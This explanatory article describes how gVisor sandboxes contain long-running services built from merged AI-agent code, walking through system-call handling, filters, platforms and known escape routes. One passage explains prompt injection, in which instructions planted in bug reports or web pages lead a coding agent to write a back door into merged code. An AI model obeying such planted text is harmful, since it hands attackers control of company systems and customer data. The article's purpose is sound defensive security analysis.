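# Running merged AI-written code in gVisor sandboxes

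## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

gVisor is an open-source sandbox, a tool for running a program so that it has little direct contact with the machine underneath. It works by standing in for the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory, processes and devices. The gVisor project offers it for running "untrusted code, containers and applications".

AI coding agents write a growing share of the code that companies run. These agents are programs built on a language model that can edit files, run commands and propose changes to a software project. A person or another AI approves the change, and the code then runs on the company's servers, often for a long time. gVisor limits what this code can do to the machine, but it does much less to limit what the code can do with data and passwords that the company has deliberately given it.

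### From a proposal to a running service

A hypothetical company has customers who upload PDFs, and it asks an agent to write a service that shows a thumbnail of each document's first page. The service the agent writes uses a third-party image library to make the thumbnails. It also writes each thumbnail's location to the company's database, so it needs the database password.

The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the project's code that nothing else depends on yet. When the work is done, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's changes to the main branch, which is the version the company builds and deploys. Accepting the pull request merges the changes into the main branch.

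Pre-merge review covers all the checks on a change before it is merged: people reading it, AI reviewers, static analysis (tools that look for faults without running the code) and tests. Tests run the code, so the thumbnail service first executes on a build system, the machine that compiles and tests the project, before anyone has accepted it. GitHub, the platform that hosts much of the world's code, restricts this step. According to the newsletter Main Branch, since June 11, 2026, pull requests from GitHub's github-actions bot account can start a project's build and test workflows, but only after a person with write access approves. Before that date, they could not start them at all.

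It is hard to establish how much review a change gets. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports figures from the analytics vendor Faros AI, which compared each of its client organizations at its lowest and highest levels of AI use. Pull requests merged without any review were 31.3% more common at the highest level. Treude and Baltes also note that some developers now review a change inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. The share of pull requests with no recorded review is therefore an upper limit on the share that received none.

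After the merge, the build system fetches the main branch and every library the project needs, including the image library and its dependencies. Some package managers run a library's installation scripts at this point, so third-party code can execute on a machine that may hold the credentials for publishing the company's software. The build system then packs the result into a container image, a file from which a server can start the program. To deploy the service, a scheduler such as Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers, picks a server, starts the service there and supplies the database password. The service then processes any files that strangers upload.

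### Merged code and code an agent runs while it works

Agents also run plenty of code that nobody merges. While writing the thumbnail service, the agent might write a ten-line script to count the pages of a sample PDF, run it, read the answer and delete the script. Most published work from 2025 and 2026 on sandboxing AI-written code concerns scripts like this, and its advice only partly applies to merged code.

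*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026), for example, covers agents that manage Kubernetes systems. It recommends running the code they generate in short-lived sandboxes, one per session, with no standing credentials and typically no route to the outside network. This is sensible for the page-counting script but doesn't work for the thumbnail service, which needs the password to do its job and has to accept files from strangers. The company also wants the service up all the time.

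There is some evidence on how long merged agent code stays around. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects, each for at least five months. Later commits had changed or deleted about 24% of the lines from assistants that a developer supervises, such as GitHub Copilot, and 38% of the lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent. For human code the figure was 34.5%. (All three percentages give each pull request the same weight, so that a few enormous ones do not swamp the rest.)

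It is less clear whether agent code outlasts human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports 88 versions of the analysis and finds that the answer for Devin depends on how survival is measured. The comparison hardly matters here, because most of the agents' lines were still in place months later either way. This is indirect evidence about how long the code runs, since code can stay in a repository without running, and some of these projects may never run as a live service.

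### How much code this is

GitHub's yearly figures, released on October 28, 2026, show that more than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests in one month, roughly six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). An unknown share of them were never merged. For comparison, developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests, agent-drafted or not, in the twelve months to September 30.

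The share is higher inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merges. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions by September, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the prospectus or disclose how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits.

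The figure of 45 is also surprisingly high compared with an earlier one. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Some of the gap is probably a difference in measurement, since the 8 describes a typical engineer and the 45 is an average, which a few very heavy users of agents can pull up. But output may really have grown more than fivefold in one quarter. Anthropic itself warned that lines of code overstate productivity. For sandboxing, however, the volume of code is close to the right measure, because a useless line can fail or hide a back door just as a useful one can.

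Anthropic is an unusual company. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of agent-written code after it is merged, cites press reports that AI wrote 75% of new code at Google in 2026 and as much as 30% at Microsoft in 2025.

AI-written code is hard to identify after it is merged. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. In the data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for the agent's own account name, the kind of signal most adoption studies rely on, found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Some other tools leave almost no trace in commits. A company that wanted to sandbox only the AI-written parts of its software would have trouble finding them, which is a decent reason to sandbox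 whole services regardless of who wrote each line.

### Three ways merged code does harm

Merged code can fail because of an honest mistake, without ever being hostile or coming under attack. Suppose the agent left out a limit on page size. If a customer uploads an architect's plan with a single page several meters wide, the service tries to hold the whole picture in memory, and the server runs out.

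Some mistakes get through review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% were followed by a fix to the change they had introduced. Within the same projects, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times those for human changes. The data are from roughly the first half of 2025, several model generations ago, and a fix does not prove that anyone was harmed. Better review helps but does not catch everything. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached production.

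**An outsider may exploit a flaw in the code.** The agent, or the people who wrote the image library, made an error in good faith, and an attacker finds it. Software that decodes PDFs and images is a natural target because it has to parse complicated files from unknown senders. The attacker builds a PDF that makes the library write past the end of a block of memory, and uses that to run their own instructions inside the service. The attacker now controls the running process and can access everything the service could, even though the code on disk is still exactly what the reviewers approved. The gVisor project's documentation gives a similar example, in which an attacker takes over a web server through a bug in its PHP code.

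A reviewer would have had a hard time preventing this because the agent's change contains one ordinary call to a well-known library, and the flaw is inside the library.

**Malicious code** is hostile from the start, and it can reach the main branch through a dependency or through the agent. Someone who gains control of the image library, for example, can publish a new version that also sends any passwords it finds to their own server. This can happen even when the agent's own code is harmless. The agent itself is vulnerable because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are reading. An attacker can plant instructions in a bug report, a web page or a tool's description and get the agent to write a back door into the thumbnail service, which is usually called prompt injection. Attackers can also tamper with the agent's software directly. According to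 a caption in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the code-editor company Cursor said that year that a maliciously modified version of the Claude Code extension was available.

Narasimha makes a similar distinction, listing planted content, compromised tools and the malicious code that results from them separately from "benign failure", where no adversary is present. That list covers agents acting live, with their own credentials. In merged code, a planted instruction faces the extra obstacle of review, but if it gets through, it keeps working long after the agent's session has ended.

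Carelessness and sabotage can look identical in a pull request. A missing check on a file name, for example, may be either. Sandboxes are appealing partly because they restrict what a process can do regardless of the intention behind the code.

### One kernel for every container

How far the damage spreads beyond the thumbnail service depends a great deal on the kernel.

The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, where instructions that control devices like the disk or network card do not work, and reserves the unrestricted mode for the kernel. To read an uploaded PDF, the thumbnail service therefore makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor switches to the kernel's code, and the kernel checks that the service may read the file, copies the contents into the service's memory, and returns control to the service. Making one thumbnail takes many such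 calls, including those to open the file, get more memory, connect to the database, and write the finished picture.

Most companies would deploy the service in a container, which is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes. The server's kernel, called the host kernel, creates this view, which makes the container look like a separate computer from the inside. A container normally has no kernel of its own, so if twenty containers run on a server, all twenty make their system calls to the host kernel.

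If the kernel code behind one of those calls has a flaw, any program that can make the call can try to trigger it. An attacker who has taken over the thumbnail service with a crafted PDF can make the call with carefully chosen arguments and gain the kernel's privileges, and with them control of the whole server, including the other nineteen containers and their passwords. This is called an escape, and Narasimha notes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for one. The gVisor project describes a program confined only by Linux's own security features as "only one system call away from host compromise".

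Linux offers ways to limit a program's access to the kernel. The best known is a seccomp filter, a set of rules that restricts which system calls a process may make. An operator could work out which calls the thumbnail service needs and block the others. But the filter has to fit the program closely to give much protection, and one loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. Some calls are also very broad. For example, ioctl covers a huge range of device-specific operations, and a program that needs it is difficult to filter safely. Filters are harder to maintain when agents merge changes every day, because any update to the image library may introduce a call that the existing filter blocks. Another weakness is that the filter runs inside the kernel it is supposed to protect.

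This has little bearing on the architect's oversized plan, because a program that runs out of memory isn't probing the kernel for flaws. It matters for the crafted PDF and the poisoned library, but only if the attacker wants the rest of the server. An attacker who only wants the company's database needs no kernel flaw, because the service already has the password. gVisor is meant to stop the attacker who wants the rest of the server. It puts its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the service and the host's kernel.

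## How gVisor handles system calls in place of the host kernel

gVisor is a userspace kernel: it answers another program's system calls without having any kernel privileges itself. (Userspace is everything that runs outside the kernel.) When the thumbnail service asks to open a PDF, the request goes to gVisor instead of the host kernel.

To handle system calls itself, gVisor needs its own version of nearly everything Linux does for a program. Its developers rewrote the Linux system call interface from scratch in the programming language Go, along with memory management, filesystems, networking, signals and process management. The thumbnail service doesn't have to change, because it makes the same system calls as it would on Linux and gVisor handles them.

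The gVisor project suggests running dmesg, which prints the kernel's log, as an easy way to see the difference. Inside a gVisor sandbox, the log contains lines like "Committing treasure map to memory" because gVisor generates a joke log for any program that requests it.

### Filters, ptrace sandboxes and virtual machines

A seccomp filter only determines which system calls go ahead. If it lets the thumbnail service open files, the host kernel's file-opening code still runs on whatever arguments the service supplies. gVisor interprets the service's calls and their arguments in its own code and forwards none of the calls to the host kernel. If that code needs something from the host kernel, it makes a separate call with arguments it fills in itself.

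Some sandboxes use ptrace, a Linux debugging feature that lets one process stop another and inspect it. The sandbox stops the program at every system call, checks the arguments against a policy and, if they pass, lets the call continue into the host kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* lists two weaknesses of this design. The host kernel's code for an approved call may contain a flaw. A program with several threads can also evade the check if one thread asks to open a harmless file and, after the sandbox checks the name, a second thread overwrites it in memory before the host kernel reads it. gVisor avoids both problems because it never passes the program's call through to the host kernel.

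A virtual machine also has its own kernel, usually a complete copy of Linux. That kernel is built to run on hardware, so a host program called the virtual machine monitor imitates a disk, a network card and other devices. gVisor gets files and memory from the host through ordinary system calls, so it needs no imitated hardware. It can therefore return memory to the host when the service is less busy, whereas a virtual machine typically reserves its memory in advance. The virtual machine has an advantage with files because its kernel can cache recently read data in its own memory. gVisor goes back to the host for many operations, which makes some programs slower.

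### The parts of a sandbox

An operator installs gVisor as a program called runsc. Docker and Kubernetes use a separate program, the container runtime, to start containers, and they work with runtimes that follow the Open Container Initiative's standard. Because runsc follows this standard, the company can move the thumbnail service into gVisor by changing its server configuration. The agent and the reviewers don't have to do anything differently. Except for some incompatible programs, the code and the container image don't have to change either.

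When Kubernetes starts the service, runsc sets up the sandbox and starts two processes. One is the Sentry, which acts as the service's kernel. It contains the rewritten parts of Linux and is the largest component of gVisor. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, so if the company put each of the twenty containers on its server into a separate sandbox, an attacker who took over one Sentry would not thereby control the other nineteen.

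The other process is the Gofer, which gives the Sentry access to permitted files. Each container has one. Google built gVisor for its own services, many of which keep files on remote systems that require credentials. The Sentry works right next to hostile code, so Google's engineers assumed that an attacker might take it over and did not want it to hold those credentials. According to gVisor (2023), they had a trusted process outside the sandbox handle remote files, then used the same process for local files to keep the design simple.

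The Sentry also contains netstack, gVisor's own network stack, which turns a program's data into packets and back. The last component, the platform, intercepts the service's system calls and passes them to the Sentry. gVisor supports two platforms, and the Sentry does the same work with either.

### Asking for a process number and reading from a pipe

A program calls getpid, one of the simplest system calls, to get its own process number, perhaps to write it into a log. The platform intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry keeps a table of the processes in the sandbox, finds the thumbnail service in it and returns the number, say 7, without querying the host kernel. The number applies only inside the sandbox, so an unrelated process outside it may also be number 7.

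Some calls never reach the Sentry. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (Tan and He, 2021) describes a small library that the Sentry supplies to programs in the sandbox and that answers several calls itself. Tan and He are engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company that runs gVisor on its servers.

A pipe carries data from one process to another. Suppose the thumbnail service starts a helper program to shrink the picture and reads the result from a pipe. Both processes run inside the sandbox, and the pipe exists only in the Sentry. If the helper has already written something, the Sentry copies it to the service.

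If the pipe is still empty, the service has to wait, which can lead to a host call. The Sentry is written in Go, and the Go runtime (the supporting code built into every Go program) schedules the Sentry's work on threads, which the host kernel runs on processors. When a thread has nothing left to do, the runtime may call the host's futex, a system call that puts a thread to sleep until another one wakes it. Once the helper writes its picture, the runtime wakes a thread and the read finishes.

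The service asked to read a pipe, but the host kernel received a futex call to put one of the Sentry's threads to sleep. The service can influence when the Sentry makes this call but cannot choose its arguments. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, reports that futex is by far the Sentry's most frequent host call.

### Opening an uploaded PDF

The uploaded PDF is on the host's disk, so reading it has to involve the host kernel. In gVisor's default mode, directfs, the Sentry opens files itself, within limits. In the older mode, it has to request them from the Gofer.

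*Goferless Filesystem Available* (Ranjan, 2023) reports that directfs became the default on May 18, 2023, and gVisor's *Filesystem* documentation confirms that it still is. The gVisor project's overview still describes a Sentry that cannot open files, which is correct only when directfs is turned off.

gVisor sets up directfs before the service starts. The Gofer assembles the container's files in a separate directory and makes that directory the root of its own filesystem. The Sentry gets an empty directory as its root, so it cannot reach any host file by path. The Gofer then sends the Sentry a file descriptor for each directory tree the container may use. A file descriptor is a number that refers to an open file or directory, and a process that holds one can use that file or directory without any other access to it.

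Now suppose that a customer uploads plan.pdf and the service asks to open /uploads/plan.pdf:

1. The platform brings the call to the Sentry, which works out that /uploads belongs to a directory tree for which it holds a descriptor.
2. The Sentry makes a host call of its own, openat, which opens a file relative to a directory that is already open.
3. The host kernel opens the PDF and returns a new descriptor to the Sentry.
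4. The Sentry keeps this descriptor and gives the service a number from its own table. When the service reads from that number, the Sentry reads from the host's descriptor and copies the contents over.

The host kernel enforces a seccomp filter on the Sentry itself. The filter allows openat only with a flag that forbids following a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another path. Without this protection, an attacker might use a link called plan.pdf to reach a password file elsewhere on the server.

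With directfs off, the Sentry's filter forbids openat, so the Sentry sends a message to the Gofer, which opens the PDF on its behalf. This is slower because file operations require messages between two processes, but safer because an attacker who has taken over the Sentry can make fewer host calls. With directfs on, the Sentry also needs the same privileges as the Gofer, including one that overrides ordinary file permissions. The gVisor project acknowledges that directfs relies less on the system call filter and more on Linux's own methods for isolating files.

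Dangerzone, an application from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, uses gVisor to convert potentially dangerous documents into safe PDFs for journalists. It turns off directfs, which gVisor enables by default. Dangerzone's *Commit graph* (2024) shows that Etienne Perot, one of gVisor's developers, disabled directfs there because it permits openat and Dangerzone does not need the speed. The developers had to turn it back on in October 2024 because disabling it caused trouble on Linux systems with a certain security setting, but they turned it off again three weeks later.

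The thumbnail service does a similar job, and it probably spends more time decoding each document than opening it. I expect the same setting to suit it, though the company should measure this first.

An operator can avoid some host file calls by packing files that never change, such as the service's program files, into a read-only format called EROFS. The Sentry then reads them as if they were part of its memory.

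### Sending a packet

After making a thumbnail, the service sends the picture's location to the database, which runs on another server. If it ran directly on Linux, the service would use the host kernel's network code to do this. Gudger (2020), in *gVisor Networking Security*, put that code at about 1.1 million lines, several times the size of all of gVisor at the time. Programs could set over 150 options on the most common kinds of network connection alone. Google's developers wrote netstack so that sandboxed programs would not have direct access to the host's network code.

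gVisor's *Networking Guide* describes what happens instead. Docker or Kubernetes gives each container a virtual network card, and at start-up the Sentry copies the card's addresses and routes into netstack. The Sentry also receives a single raw socket, a connection to the card that carries finished packets.

When the service sends its database update, netstack splits the data into packets if necessary and adds headers containing each packet's destination and the information the other side needs to reassemble the data. It puts the packets into a queue, and another part of the Sentry writes them in batches to the raw socket. The host kernel sends them through the virtual card. A reply from the database takes the same route in reverse, and netstack holds it until the service reads from the connection.

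The host kernel still handles packets, but it no longer tracks the service's connections or processes the many options a program can set on them. In 2020, netstack needed at most three different host calls to read and write packets. Gudger argues that the host's packet-handling code has had more scrutiny than most because it has always had to handle untrusted traffic.

Traffic between two processes in the same sandbox stays within the Sentry. For other traffic, netstack keeps the service from reaching the host kernel, but by default it doesn't restrict which servers the service may contact. The company has to set those limits separately.

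An operator can also switch netstack off and have the Sentry use the host's network code, usually for speed. The service's calls still don't pass straight through to the host, but the Sentry must be allowed to make 15 more host calls, by Gudger's count, some of which create new file descriptors. Another setting removes outside networking, which would be safest but would cut the thumbnail service off from its database. gVisor's *Networking* documentation also describes an experimental mode in which the Sentry hands its packets to a separate program that can filter them.

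### How Systrap intercepts a call

In all four examples, the platform passed the service's system call to the Sentry. Systrap, the default platform, does this with seccomp, a Linux feature that companies also use to block unwanted calls. Systrap's filter catches every system call the service makes, and the host kernel then interrupts the service so that gVisor can handle the call.

The service's code runs in threads that gVisor has prepared, called stub threads. Before a stub thread runs any of the service's code, it installs the seccomp filter and a signal handler, a function that runs when the kernel interrupts the thread with a signal. The handler has its own stack, an area of working memory, and the Sentry can read and change this area too. gVisor's *The systrap platform* and the project's gVisor package documentation describe what happens when the service makes a system call:

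1. The processor switches to the host kernel, which runs the filter before acting on the request. The filter returns the result "trap", so the host kernel does not carry out the call and sends the thread a signal named SIGSYS.
2. To deliver the signal, the host kernel saves the thread's registers on the handler's stack. Registers are the processor's small working stores, and at this moment they hold the number of the system call and its arguments.
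3. The signal handler starts and notifies the Sentry. The saved registers are in shared memory, so the Sentry can see which call the service wanted.
4. The Sentry does the work and writes the result into the saved registers.
5. The Sentry marks the request as finished in the shared memory and wakes the stub thread with a futex call.
6. The handler returns, and the host kernel loads the saved registers back into the processor. The service continues with the result in the place where Linux would have put it.

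gVisor handles page faults in much the same way, using a different signal. A page fault occurs when a program touches memory that the kernel has not made ready for it yet.

Running the filter and delivering a signal take time, so Systrap has a shortcut for Intel and AMD processors. Bogomolov (2023) explains in *Releasing Systrap* that programs often make system calls with the same pair of instructions, one that loads the call's number and one that makes the call. The pair takes up seven bytes, just enough room for a jump instruction. The first time the service makes a call from such a place, gVisor can replace the pair with a jump to its own code. Later calls from that place then reach the Sentry without a SIGSYS signal. Systrap did not have this shortcut for ARM processors when Bogomolov wrote.

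The shortcut only improves speed. If an attacker takes over the thumbnail service and writes a new system call instruction into its memory, the seccomp filter still catches the call.

Systrap directly exposes to the service the host kernel code that runs the filter and delivers the signals. This is far less than the code behind all of Linux's system calls, but a flaw in it could matter even if the Sentry had no flaws.

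### KVM and the older ptrace platform

The other supported platform uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. It uses the processor's virtualization features, but gVisor still doesn't emulate devices or run a second copy of Linux.

Intel and AMD processors have privilege levels called rings. Ordinary programs run in ring 3 and the kernel in ring 0. For virtual machines, the processor provides a second set, guest ring 3 and guest ring 0, so that a guest kernel can control its own machine without controlling the host.

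On the KVM platform, the thumbnail service runs in guest ring 3. When it makes a system call, the processor switches to guest ring 0, where the Sentry runs in place of the Linux kernel that a virtual machine would normally have. The Sentry can handle getpid and return directly to the service without involving the host kernel.

To make a host system call, the Sentry has to leave the virtual machine through a VM exit. It then continues as an ordinary process in host ring 3 and makes the call from there. Tan and He explain that the Sentry's memory has the same addresses inside and outside the virtual machine, so its code can use the same data before and after the switch.

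KVM works best when gVisor runs directly on a physical machine. Most companies rent cloud servers that are themselves virtual machines, so KVM would have to run one virtual machine inside another, which is called nested virtualization. This makes exits slow, because the cloud provider's virtualization software has to intervene when the inner machine exits. Some cloud servers and processors don't support nested virtualization. gVisor's *Platform Guide* therefore recommends KVM for physical machines and Systrap for virtual ones. A company that runs its thumbnail service on ordinary rented servers can keep the default, Systrap.

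Until mid-2023, the default was a third platform, based on ptrace. The host kernel stopped the service at each system call and handed control to the Sentry. This method worked almost anywhere but was slow. Unlike the ptrace sandboxes described earlier, this platform never let a call continue into the host kernel. The developers no longer support it and expect to remove its code eventually.

### Restrictions on the Sentry itself

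The Sentry has to process whatever a hostile program sends it, so an attacker may find a flaw in it and take it over. gVisor's developers therefore restrict the Sentry with the same Linux features that confine ordinary containers, which gives the attacker a second barrier to get through. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy describes gVisor as a two-layer sandbox.

The Sentry's seccomp filter is the most important of these restrictions. It is separate from the filter that Systrap uses to catch the service's calls. According to Perot, the Sentry builds its filter at start-up from the settings that affect which host calls it will need, such as the platform and whether it uses the host's network code. It lists the permitted calls, with conditions on the arguments where necessary, and translates the list into a program of at most 4,096 instructions. It then loads the program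 into the host kernel, which applies it from then on.

The filter forbids the host calls that start a new program (exec) and, in the usual configuration, open a network connection (connect). The thumbnail service can still do both, because the Sentry implements both itself. If an attacker takes over the Sentry and tries a forbidden host call, the host kernel kills the sandbox, according to gVisor (2019).

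This filter has to allow the host calls that the Sentry makes, which gVisor's developers know, rather than the calls that the thumbnail service makes. An agent can therefore merge a new version of the image library without anyone adjusting the filter. A flaw in a permitted host call could still let an attacker escape the sandbox.

The same 2019 account gives a rough idea of how much the filter removes. Linux had about 350 system calls at the time. The Sentry implemented 237 of them for sandboxed programs and needed at most 68 host calls to do so, 53 of them basic and 15 for networking. Gudger attributes 15 extra calls to the mode that uses the host's network code, so the Sentry probably needed closer to 53 with netstack. Both counts predate directfs, which added host calls for opening and changing files. The number of calls is also only a crude measure of risk, because some calls have much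 more code behind them than others.

Linux namespaces further limit the Sentry. A namespace gives a process its own view of some part of the system, such as files, user accounts or network devices. The Sentry's view of the filesystem is empty apart from what the Gofer provides, and its network view contains only the devices that Docker or Kubernetes set up for the container.

runsc normally needs administrator rights when it starts, mainly to set up networking. This may seem odd for a security tool. Once the set-up is complete, though, gVisor restarts itself without those rights, before any of the service's code has run. The Sentry then works with minimal privileges in an isolated user namespace, although with directfs these include the extra file privileges mentioned above.

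An attacker who controls the thumbnail service would have to find a flaw in the Sentry, and then another in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry can still reach, to break out through system calls. The gVisor project points out that the two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to be in both. This argument is weaker for events that the host kernel and the processor still handle directly, such as hardware interrupts, because an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw there without first taking over the Sentry.

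### Rules for gVisor's own code

The Sentry would be a poor barrier if it had as many exploitable flaws as the kernel it stands in for. The *Security Model* sets out rules meant to prevent this.

**No system call goes straight through to the host.** Every call that gVisor supports has its own implementation in the Sentry. If the developers haven't written one, the service can't use that call. Forwarding a difficult call to Linux would often be easier, but it would again expose flaws in Linux's version to attack. For the same reason, the developers generally leave out specialized features that few programs need.

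**The Sentry is written entirely in Go.** Linux is written mostly in C, which does not stop a program from writing past the end of a block of memory, as the image library did with the crafted PDF. Go checks such accesses while the program runs, and it manages memory automatically, which keeps code from using memory it has already freed. This removes a large class of flaws from the Sentry, but a developer can still forget a permission check. It also doesn't fix the bugs in the image library, which runs inside the sandbox.

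gVisor's developers don't allow the Sentry to use CGo, the usual way to call C code from a Go program, because a flaw in the C code would bypass Go's protections. They also keep outside libraries out of the core of the Sentry, with few exceptions, whereas the thumbnail service depends on an image library that nobody at the company has read.

A kernel sometimes has to use Go's "unsafe" package to handle memory in ways that Go's checks would not permit. In gVisor, only files whose names end in "unsafe.go" may use this package, so a reviewer knows where to look for the riskiest code.

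The developers also test the Sentry continuously by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails.

### From Google to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation

Google released gVisor as open source in 2018 and controlled the project until 2026, when it offered it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that also oversees Kubernetes. According to Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, Google applied on September 7 and the foundation accepted the project on September 28. Google Open Source Blog's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) announced the donation more widely on November 5. gVisor now has "Sandbox" status at the foundation, which is the name of the first stage for new projects and not a measure of security.

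Perot and Chen give several reasons for the move. Google and some other large users have changes to the Linux kernel that make gVisor considerably faster, but Linux's maintainers declined to include them because gVisor belonged entirely to Google. Cloud providers may also have been reluctant to depend on a competitor's project. Security auditors often treat "virtual machine" as a synonym for "secure", which has made gVisor hard to sell, even though, by the project's own record, gVisor defends against 96% of the serious Linux kernel flaws the project tracks.

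According to gVisor's governance document, the project's maintainers now run it under the foundation's rules. Ant Group, Modal (a cloud computing company) and Tines (which makes automation software) have committed to joining Google as maintainers. OpenAI, Tencent and NVIDIA plan to keep contributing code. In October, Perot and Chen wrote that the project would adopt a voting system based on organizations over the following months, so that Google could no longer make governance decisions alone. It is too early to tell how much this will change in practice. Who maintains gVisor matters to a company that wants to run its services in it for years, because the company will depend on someone fixing flaws in the Sentry throughout that time.

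The gVisor project's list of users includes several AI companies. Anthropic uses gVisor to contain the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, and OpenAI uses it for "some higher-risk tasks". Engineers at Tencent report on the gVisor blog that they run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. However, these examples involve code that an AI system runs while it works or trains, and most of these sandboxes probably don't last long.

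Other users are closer to the thumbnail service. Google runs its own production services in gVisor and uses it for Cloud Run and App Engine, which host customers' finished applications. DigitalOcean uses it for a similar product. Cloudflare has used it to build customers' websites, a stage when a library's installation scripts may run. By December 2021, Ant Group had more than 100,000 gVisor instances in production, which handled transactions during the Singles Day sales, among the world's largest shopping events. This deployment predates AI coding agents, but it shows that a company can run its own long-lived services in gVisor at large scale.

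## Which attacks the sandbox stops

Suppose an attacker has taken over the thumbnail service with a crafted PDF, then tries to break into the other nineteen containers on the server by exploiting a known flaw in the Linux kernel.

In an ordinary container, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw through a system call could take over the whole host. In gVisor, that call goes to the Sentry instead of the host kernel, so the attack fails unless the Sentry has a similar flaw.

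Brewer (2020), in *gVisor*, describes a flaw in Linux's code for raw network packets, found by an employee of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A program with the CAP_NET_RAW privilege, which Docker grants by default, could use the flaw to corrupt memory and become root, the administrator account with unlimited rights. gVisor withholds this privilege by default, and even a program that has it can't trigger the flaw, because netstack doesn't contain the faulty code. Brewer, a vice president at Google Cloud, still advised gVisor's users to update their servers, because each server also runs system containers outside the sandbox.

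The security argument for gVisor has three premises:

1. A program in the sandbox cannot make system calls to the host kernel directly.
2. The Sentry's code is separate from Linux's, so it is unlikely to have the same flaws.
3. An attacker who takes over the Sentry can still make only a restricted set of host calls.

If all of them hold, an attacker has to get through two barriers, the Sentry and the restrictions around it. Most known exceptions involve code that runs outside the Sentry.

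### Host code that a program can still reach

gVisor is strict about system calls, but a program also affects the host kernel in other ways. Systrap itself relies on the host's filter and signal code, and the host kernel also responds when the processor reports a fault. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of POPSS, an older flaw that an attacker could exploit just by running instructions on the processor, without any particular system call or file. The Xen hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, was vulnerable too. gVisor leaves the defense against such flaws to the host.

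On the KVM platform, the service runs on top of the host's virtualization code, in which two flaws were reported in autumn 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw that exposed host memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a web hosting company. Researchers ran code on the host only in lab tests. The next month, researchers read 127 GB of memory from a DigitalOcean host through another flaw, which affected AMD machines with nested virtualization, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026).

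Both attacks started in a virtual machine, where an attacker can often control the guest kernel. On gVisor's KVM platform, the Sentry replaces that kernel, so a program may have to take over the Sentry before it can carry out either attack. The Systrap platform doesn't use KVM. But the company's rented server is probably also a virtual machine. If another customer of the cloud provider broke out of their virtual machine and read the physical host's memory, gVisor could not protect the thumbnail service's data.

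GPUs are another exception. A program that computes on an NVIDIA GPU needs NVIDIA's driver, part of which runs in the host kernel. gVisor can't replace the driver with its own code, so it forwards a limited set of the program's requests to the driver. The program could then exploit a flaw in how the driver handles those requests. The thumbnail service can run on an ordinary processor, so the company has good reason to leave GPU access off.

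Code that prepares the sandbox is harder to avoid. Before the Sentry starts, other programs on the host have to unpack the container image and arrange its files. On many Kubernetes servers, a program called containerd does much of this. Google Cloud published a bulletin in 2026 about several containerd flaws, one of which let an attacker read arbitrary host files through the command that displays a container's logs. The bulletin warns that GKE Sandbox does not protect the host from these attacks, because containerd acts before gVisor starts. (GKE is Google's managed Kubernetes service, and GKE Sandbox is its gVisor option.)

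Flaws of this type are of little use to an attacker who can only send a crafted PDF, because the service is already running when the PDF arrives. They are more useful to an attacker who gets malicious code merged, because the company builds its container image from the merged code, and a compromised library's installation script may be able to put files into that image. The two-barrier argument is therefore weaker against malicious merged code than against an outsider who exploits an honest mistake.

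### How different the Sentry is from Linux

gVisor's separate code protects well against slips in how Linux's programmers wrote a particular function, such as the packet flaw in Brewer's example, but less well against mistakes in the underlying idea. gVisor is meant to be "bug-for-bug compatible" with Linux, so its developers have to solve many of the same problems and can make the same mistakes.

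In 2021, runc, the program that normally starts Docker containers, had a flaw that let an attacker gain access to the host's files by swapping a symbolic link at the right moment during set-up. runsc prepares a container's files in a similar way, and the gVisor project had to patch it too. The flaw was in gVisor's set-up code, which resembles other container software more than the Sentry does.

The Sentry also has its own flaws, and writing it in Go has not prevented all memory errors. *gvisor lpe* (justi.cz, 2018) describes a bug in how the Sentry counted the users of a block of shared memory. The count could drop too low while a process was still using the block. The Sentry then gave the same memory to another process, possibly one with more privileges, and the first process could overwrite the second one's data. An attacker could use this bug to become root inside the sandbox but not to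 escape it.

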